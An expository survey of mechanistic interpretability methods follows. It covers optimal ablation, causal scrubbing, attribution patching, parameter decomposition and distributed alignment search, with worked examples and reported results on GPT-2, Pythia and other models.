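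A short proof supports optimal ablation. Let g(a) be the expected loss with the unit fixed at a. Zero ablation has an expected loss of g(0), and mean ablation has an expected loss of g at the unit's mean activation. Resampling draws its replacement independently of the current input, so its expected loss is the average of g over the values it draws. An average of g cannot be lower than its minimum, g(a*), so no replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower expected loss than optimal ablation.

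All these methods delete all the information the unit carried about the input. Li and Janson conclude that any loss beyond g(a*) must come from spoofing. For h1 in the first row of the table, the loss is 2 with resampling and 1 with the best constant, so half of the resampling loss is due to spoofing.

No formula gives a* for a real network. Li and Janson start from the unit's mean and improve it by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, while keeping the weights fixed. The descent may not reach the best constant, in which case the measured importance is somewhat too high.

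They compared six kinds of replacement for the attention heads and feedforward blocks of GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task.

| Replacement | Importance under optimal ablation as a share of importance under this method (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
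| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

If the argument about spoofing is right, spoofing accounts for about two-thirds of a typical unit's importance under mean ablation and more than four-fifths under resampling. The choice of replacement also changes how units rank by importance. The ranking from zero ablation matches the one from counterfactual ablation much less closely than the other methods' rankings do.

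Li and Janson take the high correlation between optimal and counterfactual ablation as a sign that both mostly measure deletion. The strength of this evidence depends on the matched prompts. Their prompts used new names with no repetition, and prompts that only swap the two names can rank the same heads very differently.

Optimal ablation has also been used to test circuits, by ablating every connection outside a circuit and measuring how well the remaining ones reproduce the full network's predictions. Among circuits of 1,000 connections, the best loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Much of this advantage arises because optimal ablation fits its constants to reduce this same loss.

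A comparison with the circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand is more informative. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the handmade one. Under the other methods, an automatic search found circuits smaller than the handmade one with losses 84% to 85% lower. If the handmade circuit contains the right parts, missing parts can't explain its higher loss under those methods, and spoofing by the ablated units is a plausible cause. However, this reasoning assumes that the handmade circuit is complete, which nobody has proved.

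Optimal ablation also changed which layers appeared to matter for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant instead of adding noise to them. This lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 8.7%, whereas noise lowered it to 12.3%. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token of the prompt then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest figure with noise was 20.2%. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise.

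The higher peak is partly a result of the fitting, because Li and Janson chose the constant to minimize the probability left unrecovered after the restoration. The same fitting should have raised the figures for the middle layers too, but they fell. This makes the sharper contrast between layers more convincing than the height of the peak.

A unit with no importance under optimal ablation may still affect the prediction. In the min(h2, h3) version of the three-unit network, h2 has an importance of 0, although turning it off when the other units are on lowers y by 1. The three-module objection also applies, because the constant fitted for the second module would be zero, which activates the third. This is a practical concern because the indirect-object circuit contains backup heads.

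The minimum may also reflect information that the constant adds, as well as the information that ablation removes. Li and Janson acknowledge that any constant may convey at least weak information to later layers. This information can improve the model's predictions. If nine out of ten test prompts had the answer "Mary", replacing a head's output with a constant that promoted "Mary" would do little damage, so a head that supplies the name would look less important than on a more varied set of prompts.

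### Resampling guided by a hypothesis

Explanations of a network usually include claims about what a unit computes, which ordinary ablation cannot test. Chan and colleagues designed causal scrubbing to test these claims. It replaces a unit's activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right.

Suppose a network takes three numbers as input, and we hypothesize that unit A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, unit B does the same for the second number, unit D combines the two results, and unit C is irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number greater than 3, so copying A's activation from one to the other should not change the network's output, even though all three numbers differ. C's activation can come from any input.

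The full algorithm makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis permits.

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and keep its label for scoring.
2. Begin at the output and consider the units that feed into it. For each unit in the hypothesis, draw another input that agrees with the reference input on the feature this unit supposedly computes.
3. For all the other units that feed into the same place, draw one input completely at random and use their activations on it.
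4. Make each input drawn in step 2 the new reference input for its unit. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the units that feed into that one, and continue back to the network's input.
5. Compute the output from all these replacements together and score it. Repeat with new draws and average the scores.

The algorithm can use a different replacement value on each path from a unit to the output, as if the network contained a separate copy of the unit for every path. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, so detailed hypotheses can be very slow to test.

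The irrelevant units in step 3 share one random input because Chan and colleagues wanted them to keep some of their usual correlations. Drawing a separate input for each unit would test the stronger claim that these correlations don't matter either.

The final score is the percentage of loss recovered:

100 · (loss with shuffled outputs − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled outputs − ordinary loss)

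The loss here compares the network's output with the correct label. An explanation scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged, and 0% if the result is no better than shuffling the outputs, which means scoring each one against the label of a randomly chosen input.

Chan and colleagues applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each. Their existing informal explanation was that two heads check that the string has as many opening as closing parentheses, and a third checks that every opening parenthesis is closed later.

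To test this, they took the outputs of the first two heads from random strings that agreed with the reference string on the first check, and the third head's output from a random string that agreed with it on the second. Everything else that fed directly into the classifier came from an unrelated string. The table gives results for this explanation and two refinements of it.

| Explanation tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
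|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| The two checks | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, with a further check that the string begins with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| A more detailed version, including where the heads get their information | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| None (shuffled outputs) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

Adding the further check reduced the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. But no one could have inferred from a score of 88% alone that the check was missing, because a hypothesis can score well even if its features are only closely correlated with the ones the network uses.

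In another test, the researchers specified that the first two heads depend on a particular head in the first layer, and recovered 88% of the loss. They still recovered 84% when they replaced that head's output with its output on a random string, although they had thought it essential to this step.

The 72% is also less impressive than it sounds. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.573, less than half the scrubbed network's 1.22. The scrubbed network still classifies 82% of the strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", but its loss is higher because it is very confident when it is wrong. The same overconfidence greatly raises the loss with shuffled outputs, which makes 1.22 look good in comparison.

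In the comments on Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a shorter account of the method, an author later regretted having thought that these percentages were easy to interpret. In a review there, an author called the results on the indirect-object task mediocre and wrote that the method's main contribution was negative results about existing explanations, which helped persuade Redwood Research to abandon interpretability a few months later. The reviewer still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. The comments also include a proposal to judge explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

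### Loss against the labels or distance between outputs

Two networks can have the same average loss but compute very different functions. Suppose a network computes sin(x), and a researcher tests an explanation of it on data where every label is 0. The average squared error over a full cycle is 1/2. If scrubbing changed the network's function to cos(x), the error would still be 1/2, so the loss would not show the change. The researcher could detect it by measuring the average squared distance between the two outputs, which is 1.

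*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) reports failures of this kind in artificial computational graphs whose workings were known. The method identified the correct hypotheses and could measure how wrong a hypothesis was. But it also accepted some wrong ones, because scrubbing improved the predictions on some inputs and worsened them on others, and the two effects cancelled in the average. This can happen when the original loss is high, which leaves room for improvement.

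Comparing the loss on each input would reveal such cancellation, as well as the change from sin(x) to cos(x). But sin(x) and −sin(x) have the same squared error on every input with label 0, so a change from one to the other would show up in the outputs and not in the losses.

Chan and colleagues prefer the loss for two reasons. First, much of a network's output may be noise. The outputs of a network with random weights vary from input to input even though the network does nothing interesting, and a complete account of those outputs would have to explain the variation. Second, an explanation can match the outputs and still be wrong about the internal parts. Suppose a network has three parts, two that each add sin(x) and one that subtracts it. A hypothesis that includes only one of the adding parts reproduces the output exactly, because the other two parts cancel even when their activations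 come from a random input.

The second reason also applies to the loss, because identical outputs have identical losses. It shows that neither score is sufficient, but it isn't a reason to prefer the loss to output distance.

Output distance also cannot distinguish a helpful change from a harmful one. Suppose GPT-2 Small gives "Mary" and "John" a probability of 0.5 each. One intervention raises "Mary" to 0.9, and another lowers it to 0.1. The KL divergence from the original output is 0.51 in both cases. The loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of "Mary", falls from 0.69 to 0.11 under the first intervention and rises from 0.69 to 2.30 under the second.

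Defenders of the loss can also answer the sin(x) example by changing the score. If the aim is to explain why the network follows sin(x), the score should measure how far its output is from sin(x) rather than from the labels. This works well when researchers know which function the network computes. For most behaviours of a language model they don't, so they can only compare the ablated outputs with the original ones.

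The choice between output distance and loss depends on the aim, as it does when measuring the importance of single units. Output distance on individual inputs is suited to explaining a particular prediction, while loss is suited to explaining why the network performs well. The two scores are almost the same for a network that is nearly always right and confident, such as the parentheses classifier. When they might differ, a researcher can compute both from the same runs.

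### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Several explanations can remain possible even after a perfect score. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues claimed that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between hypotheses that give the same output on every input. A reply pointed out that it sometimes can. For example, quicksort and merge sort produce the same sorted list through different intermediate steps. A hypothesis that assigns the steps of quicksort to separate units should fail on a network that uses merge sort, but one that treats the whole network as a single unit that sorts passes in either case.

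In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how many detailed explanations of one network can pass testing. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list and test every possible circuit.

They first removed everything outside each candidate circuit and kept the 85 candidates that still computed XOR without error. For each one, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted all the activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

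They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry out its steps. They tried two ways of computing XOR:

- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

In one study, researchers tested whether a group of neurons held the value of a given step in a candidate algorithm. They replaced the group's activations with those from a run on another input, then checked whether the network's output matched what the algorithm would give if that step took its value from the other input. They found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that passed every test, including some for each candidate algorithm. The tests therefore could not establish which algorithm the network used, or which neurons held the values of its steps.

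Two circuits count as different if they differ by a single connection, so many of the 85 may be close variants, and these counts do not mean that the network contains thousands of unrelated mechanisms. However, the search for interpretations considered only gates that a single neuron could represent, so it missed any that were spread over several neurons. The circuit count also depends on the replacement values. Removing a neuron amounts to zero ablation, and a circuit that works when the other neurons are set to zero might fail when they are set to their averages.

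When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. These medians leave out networks for which they found no explanation. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

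Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and give causal grounds for leaving any part out. They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That may be enough for an engineer, but it does not settle which units produced a particular answer, because two circuits made of different units cannot both be the full account.

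These networks are all tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. One of their results suggests a possible reason. When they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four and showed no clear change beyond four.

A wider range of inputs can also rule out candidate circuits. If every input turns the units of the three-unit network either all on or all off, the circuit made of h1 and h2 and the circuit made of h1 and h3 both reproduce the output exactly. An input that produces the activations (1, 1, 0) distinguishes them, because the first circuit still gives the correct output of 3 and the second gives 2. Apart from small amounts of added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so few are available for such a check. A language model can process far more, although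 researchers who test it on a single sentence template use very few of them.

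## Estimating millions of effects without running each one: gradients and learned masks

Measuring the effects of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads on one pair of prompts takes 146 runs of the network, and the number grows quickly with smaller units and larger models. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. If each neuron counts as a separate unit at every token, a prompt of 1,024 tokens has about 2.7 billion units. At 100 runs per second, patching each unit once would take about ten months. Averaging over 1,000 prompt pairs would take more than 800 years.

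Attribution patching estimates every effect from the network's gradients, without a separate run for each one. It takes three passes through the network regardless of the number of units, but it greatly underestimates some effects. A newer approach trains small networks to predict which parts of a model matter on each input.

### Replacing a rerun with a slope

The gradient of the score with respect to a unit is the rate at which the score changes when the unit's activation changes slightly. Backpropagation computes this rate for every unit in one backward pass from the score to the input, using the rates for later layers to compute those for earlier ones.

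Let n be a unit's activation on the actual prompt, n′ its activation on the other prompt, and m(n) the score as a function of that activation. A first-order Taylor approximation extends the slope at n in a straight line to n′:

m(n′) ≈ m(n) + (n′ − n) · ∂m/∂n

The unit's importance is therefore

I = m(n) − m(n′) ≈ (n − n′) · ∂m/∂n

Two forward passes give n and n′ for every unit, and one backward pass gives the gradients. Researchers had long used similar estimates to decide which parts of a network to prune. Neel Nanda proposed this version for activation patching in 2022.

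Suppose the activations in the three-unit network are (1, 1, 0.9) and the replacement value is 0. The output y = 2·h1 + max(h2, h3) has a slope of 2 in h1, which gives the correct importance of 2. Its slope in h2 is 1, so the estimate for h2 is 1, but setting h2 to 0 lowers y by only 0.1 because the maximum is then h3, which is 0.9. If h2 and h3 are both 1, removing either one alone leaves y unchanged, but the slope has no single value. Software that splits the slope evenly gives each unit 1/2, which happens to equal its Shapley value, while software that assigns it to one of them gives 1 and 0.

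When the replacement is zero, as here, the estimate is the activation times the gradient. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, used this version on six open models with up to 27 billion parameters to find neurons that help answer questions about everyday life in 16 countries. To exclude neurons that only help with the multiple-choice format, they subtracted each neuron's score on prompts that listed the answers without the question. They also excluded neurons that scored highly on a reading task whose answer was always a country named in the text. Masking the remaining neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, lowered results on cultural benchmarks by up to 30% and hardly changed results on most general language tasks. Masking them together confirms that the group matters, but it does not test the estimate for any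 single neuron.

### Flat slopes and effects that cancel

A straight line is a poor approximation if the slope at the starting point is unusually flat. This often happens in attention heads. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and a function called the softmax turns the match scores into attention weights that add up to 1. With only two tokens to attend to, the weight on the first is

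w = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the first token's match score minus the second's. If d is 6, the weight is 0.9975 and the slope is w(1 − w), or about 0.0025. Suppose that patching the first token's key changes d to −6. The weight then falls by 0.995, but the estimate is 12 × 0.0025, or 0.03. A key that controls nearly all of the head's attention looks more than thirty times less important than it is.

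Kramár and colleagues corrected this by recomputing the softmax with the patched query or key. They multiplied the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient of the score with respect to those weights, so they needed a linear approximation only for the computation after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

The second failure they found occurs when a unit affects the score through routes with opposite signs. Suppose a neuron's direct effect on the output is 10 and its effect through later layers is −9, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 11%, an error that would be harmless for most units, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, a hundredth of the true effect.

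Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream. It combines the absolute values of the resulting estimates:

GradDrop importance = 1/(L − 1) · Σ over layers ℓ of |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|

In a ten-layer model where the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other eight gives 0.01. These estimates sum to 10.08, and dividing by 9 gives 1.12. This comes close to the true effect only by chance, but it is large enough to justify an exact test of the neuron.

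GradDrop recovered three neurons in the language model Pythia-12B whose effects plain attribution patching had badly underestimated. The direct effect was about 5 times the total effect for one neuron and about 12 times for another, as one would expect if cancellation had hidden them. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

### How well the estimates found the important units

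Kramár and colleagues called the method with both corrections AtP*. They used it to choose which units to test first, then measured those units' exact effects by patching them. Underestimating a unit's effect is therefore worse than overestimating it, because the unit may never be tested, whereas an overestimate wastes only one run. They compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the units with the largest exact effects.

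The experiments used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, the model had to name the country Barcelona is in, and the replacement activations came from the same prompt about Beijing. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than exact patching in random order or several methods that patch units in groups. AtP* found important units that the plain version missed. Both were only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated snippets of text, although the activations then differ in many more ways.

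The corrections mattered less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs. Whether a unit's effects cancelled depended on the prompt, so a unit missed on one pair was often found on another. For such averages, they recommended the plain version for neurons and only the softmax correction for attention heads.

These tests measured whether the method ranked the right units near the top, not how well it estimated the sizes of their effects. They also covered only small units. Patching a whole layer changes far more at once, so a straight-line approximation is likely to be less accurate. The benchmark was exact patching of one unit at a time, so a method that missed both h2 and h3 at (1, 1, 1) would have counted as correct.

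AtP* can still miss units, so Kramár and colleagues also developed a way to put an upper limit on the effect of any unit outside the top K.

1. Set the top K units aside and repeatedly patch random subsets of the rest, including each unit with probability p.
2. For each unit, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it.
3. Choose a threshold θ and test, for each unit, the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ.
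4. Find the smallest θ for which the data reject this hypothesis for every unit at the chosen confidence level.

Testing many units does not raise the risk of a false guarantee here, because a single unit failing the test is enough to raise the limit. But the calculation assumes that the units' effects roughly add up and that the subsets' effects are roughly normally distributed.

In the three-unit network at (1, 1, 1), subsets that include h2 lower y by p more on average than subsets without it, because h3 is also in the subset with probability p. When p is small, this difference is close to 0, the effect of patching h2 alone. The limit therefore applies only to missed units patched alone, and two missed units patched together could still have a large effect.

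### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients reduce the error from a misleading slope by averaging the slope over several points between the replacement value and the actual value. When only one unit changes, the average slope times the change in activation equals the exact effect. For example, as h2 rises from 0 to 1 with h3 at 0.9, the slope is 0 until h2 reaches 0.9 and 1 after that. The average slope is 0.1, which gives the correct importance of 0.1.

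Using a separate path for every unit would require the extra computation that gradients were meant to avoid, so researchers usually move all the units together. If all three units rise in proportion from 0 to (1, 1, 0.9), h2 is always larger than h3, so the method gives h1 an importance of 2, h2 an importance of 1 and h3 an importance of 0. These values add up to the total change of 3, but the value for h2 no longer equals the effect of removing h2.

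In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients with ten steps to the hidden layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier. They note that multiplying the activation by the gradient at a single point tends to give noisy results. They then grouped channels (the outputs of single filters) that contributed together. Removing the channels most strongly linked to the class "black widow" greatly reduced recognition of those spiders and left other classes largely unaffected. They needed to remove fewer channels when they chose them by contribution instead of by activation.

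### Gradient methods in the 2025 shared task

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, lets researchers compare methods on the same models and prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on it. In the circuit-finding track, three teams submitted eight methods for ranking the connections between units. A connection's gradient estimate is the change in the sending unit's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiving unit's input.

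Each method had to supply circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. The organisers replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from a counterfactual prompt and computed

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full network) − m(empty circuit)]

where m is the logit difference between the correct answers to the two prompts. They turned f into two scores. CPR is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

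The two scores can rank circuits differently. Suppose a fourth unit subtracts 1 from the output of the three-unit network, so the full network outputs 2 and the empty circuit outputs 0. A circuit of h1 and h2 outputs 3, so f is 1.5. Leaving out the harmful unit raises CPR, but it worsens CMD because the circuit no longer behaves like the network.

The table below gives scores for the best-known methods and two of the submissions on three of the eleven combinations of model and task. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD. The names task is the indirect-object task, and the colours task asks multiple-choice questions about an object's colour.

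| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of connections | 2.30 / – | 1.21 / – | 0.85 / – |
| Gradient at one point | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Filtered connections | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |

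Random circuits had a CMD between 0.72 and 0.75 on these tasks, so every method in the table with a CMD score did far better than chance. Averaging the slope also helped a lot on the names task in Qwen-2.5.

Integrated gradients beat exact patching in Qwen-2.5, even though they only approximate it. Exact patching measures the effect of changing one connection while the rest stay intact, but the benchmark replaces most of the connections at once, so the exact effects need not be the best guide to benchmark results. Integrated gradients may do better because their path passes through states in which much of the network has changed.

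The hybrid ensemble, from a team led by Philipp Mondorf, averaged three gradient estimates with a learned mask. To learn the mask, the team started from the gradient estimates and trained a number for each connection that determined whether the circuit should keep it. The filtered method, from a team led by Yaniv Nikankin, recomputed the estimates on resampled training data and discarded connections whose effect kept changing sign. It also reserved a share of each circuit for connections with positive effects.

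Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. The hybrid had the best CPR in all three columns, but its team submitted results for only these three combinations. The filtered method covered nine combinations and did well on most, but its CMD on the colours task in Llama-3.1 was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the gradient at one point. The colours test had only 50 questions, so a lead of 1.19 over 1.16 means little. The organisers did not compare the methods' compute use, although saving compute is the main reason to use gradients. The leaderboard remains open to new entries.

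In the competition's other track, methods had to find where a model represents a given variable, such as a city's continent. The baseline was distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in a layer so that swapping values along it produces the expected answer. Adding a nonlinear function during training raised the share of successful continent swaps in Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84%, averaged over layers. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible nonlinear methods may learn to produce a variable that the model does not use.

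### Learning to predict what the network can do without

A mask like the one in the hybrid ensemble is fixed for a whole task. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, train small networks to predict a new mask for every input. They also learn the parts themselves instead of starting from neurons or heads. Their earlier method used gradients to choose the important parts on each input, and they argue that errors in those gradient estimates led it to train the wrong parts.

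Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) works on the weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads one direction of the layer's input and writes one direction of its output:

W ≈ Σ over c of U_c · V_cᵀ

There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. For each input, training then proceeds as follows.

1. A very small network for each subcomponent takes the amount that the subcomponent reads from the input and outputs a causal importance g between 0 and 1.
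2. The algorithm draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by the mask g + (1 − g)·r, which is uniform between g and 1.
3. It runs the model with all the masked subcomponents and compares the output with the original model's. It also makes this comparison with only one layer masked at a time.
4. Training penalises changes in the output, high values of g, and any difference between the original weights and the sum of the unmasked subcomponents.

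A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on. One with g = 0.95 may lose up to 5% of its strength, and one with g = 0 may take any strength from none to full. The penalty on g pushes every subcomponent's importance towards zero, while the penalty on changed outputs raises it for subcomponents that the output depends on.

The resulting importance g differs from the effect of removing a single subcomponent. Suppose the three units of the small network are subcomponents, all with activation 1. If h2 and h3 both have g = 0, the larger of their two random masks averages 2/3, so y is too low by 1/3 on average. If h2 has g = 1 and h3 has g = 0, y is always correct. With a light penalty on g, training therefore favours giving one of the two full importance and the other none, and nothing in the network determines which. Removing either one alone would leave y unchanged, so both would score 0. Bushnaq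 and colleagues acknowledge that a subcomponent can be important by their definition even if the output would survive its removal. g is also a poor measure of the size of an effect, since h1 gets 1 as well, although it contributes twice as much to y.

SPD was tested on toy models whose workings were mostly known in advance. One model squeezed five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. Given 20 subcomponents, SPD used five and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing. The five it used matched the five columns of the weight matrix almost perfectly in direction and length. SPD did equally well with 40 features in ten dimensions.

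In a harder case, a network used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, so each function had to be spread over several neurons. SPD split the input weights into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. It split the output weights into 50 that were active together on every input, while the earlier method had found about 100 separate parts. The researchers think the 50-part split is more accurate, but they had been unsure what to expect for the output weights, so this result is weaker evidence than the others. SPD also worked when the neurons were spread over two or three layers, although those results depended on the random starting values. If the penalty on g was too low, many subcomponents were active for a single feature. If it was too high, the importances fell below 1 and the outputs became less accurate.

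### From toy models to language models

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted SPD to text. A word may matter at one position and not at another, so they let the network that predicts importance use information from other tokens. They first decomposed a two-layer transformer trained to find an earlier marker in a sequence and repeat the token after it. SPD recovered the expected two steps, in which the first layer records which token follows the marker and the second layer copies it. The decomposed model's final outputs nearly matched the original's, but its first-layer attention patterns differed noticeably. Training scored only the prediction at the last token, which may have left the other positions free to change.

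Christensen and Smith then applied SPD to GPT-2 Small with just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents. Some of those in the first feedforward block were active only on one athlete's name, and suppressing them made the model much less likely to predict that athlete's sport but had little effect on its prediction for the other athlete. They suggest that some facts may originate in this first block, well before the middle layers that causal tracing had identified. However, the result would look the same if the block only helped to recognise the name and later layers supplied the sport. With so few examples, training can also build new computations out of subcomponents that the two sentences do not need. To make this harder, they added a version of the training loss that masks only some layers at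 a time.

Random masks can also miss rare combinations that break the output. Suppose an output fails only when ten particular subcomponents, each with g = 0, are all below a tenth of their strength. Uniform masks produce this combination once in ten billion draws, so training would almost never encounter it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead search for the masks that damage the output most and train against those. They point out that no earlier study had checked whether SPD's results hold under such masks.

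*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies the new method, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a whole four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The researchers report that it reproduces the model's behaviour with fewer active parts than transcoders, which approximate a layer with a simpler learned function. It also found subcomponents that span several attention heads, which patching one head at a time would split up. The researchers then edited some of the weights by hand and changed how the model predicts emotions in the way they intended. In their Alignment Forum announcement, they describe the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the model they decomposed is only a little over half the size of GPT-2 Small.

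## Using simulated internal states to predict whether an answer is correct

Interventions can help predict whether an answer is correct, as well as identify what caused it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, transplant part of a language model's internal state into other runs and check whether the same answer follows. They call this counterfactual simulation. On unfamiliar prompts, it usually predicted correctness better than the model's own confidence did. The method uses two older techniques, interchange interventions and distributed alignment search (DAS).

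### Swapping one variable between two inputs

An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about what a group of units computes. In an example from Stanford AI Lab, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two to get a value S, then adds the third. For the input (1, 3, 5), S is 4 and the output is 9. For (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. If S took its value from (4, 5, 6) while everything else came from (1, 3, 5), the output would be 9 + 5 = 14.

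The researcher then takes the units thought to hold S and copies their activations from the run on (4, 5, 6), called the source, into the run on (1, 3, 5), called the base. An output of 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 supports the hypothesis. If the units held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 3 + 5 = 12.

An interchange intervention is activation patching with a specific prediction about the network's output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source input pairs for which the output matches that prediction.

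### Finding the direction that carries a variable

A variable need not have its own neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two neurons that compute whether two inputs, x1 and x2, are both 1:

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8, which counts as "true" if positive

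The network is right on all four possible inputs. If h1 holds x1, copying h1 from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should make the output true. But h1 becomes 0.60 and h2 stays at 0.94, so the output is −0.26, which counts as false.

Each neuron holds a mixture of the two inputs, but the combination 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 equals x1 apart from rounding. Changing only this combination to its source value gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28 and an output of 0.08, which counts as true.

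DAS learns such combinations. Let r be the list of activations at the chosen place in the network, and let each row of Q be one direction, with all the directions perpendicular and of length 1. The swap is

r_new = r_base + QᵀQ·(r_source − r_base)

This replaces the part of r that lies along the directions in Q and keeps the rest. Training looks for the Q with the lowest loss:

loss(Q) = average over pairs of [ −log p(expected answer, given r_new in the base run) ]

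The hypothesis supplies the expected answers. Gradient descent changes only Q, so the network's weights stay fixed. With plain DAS, the researcher must also choose the number of directions, while a version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number.

Geiger and colleagues tested distributed alignment search (DAS) on a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. They hypothesized that the network first decides whether each pair matches. DAS found directions that reached up to 100% accuracy on its training pairs, while a search through groups of whole neurons reached 60%.

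A hypothesis can be wrong even when its accuracy is high. In the two-neuron example, treating h1 as x1 gives the expected answer for 15 of the 16 possible pairs. A network that always output "false" would give the expected answer for 12 of them.

### From swapped runs to a score

Counterfactual simulation scores one answer at a time. Suppose a prompt asks which country a city is in.

1. The researcher writes down a high-level causal model of the task. Here it is a chain in which the city determines the country, V, and V determines the answer.
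2. DAS finds the directions that carry V, using pairs of familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. Huang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 such pairs.
3. The model answers the test prompt, and the researcher stores its value of V.
4. The researcher draws k familiar prompts and runs the model on each with V replaced by the stored value.
5. The score is the share of these k runs that give the expected answer.

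For the city task, the expected answer is the one the model gave to the test prompt. Another version of the score averages the log-probability of the expected answer's first n tokens over the k runs, which avoids extracting an answer from the text.

The averaging follows from a short derivation. Let B be the background, meaning everything at that place in the network outside the directions that carry V, and let Y be the answer. Then

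P(Y | V) = Σ over B of P(Y | V, B) · P(B | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B)

The second step holds because the researcher draws the backgrounds independently of V. The score therefore estimates how reliably this value of V leads to this answer in familiar contexts.

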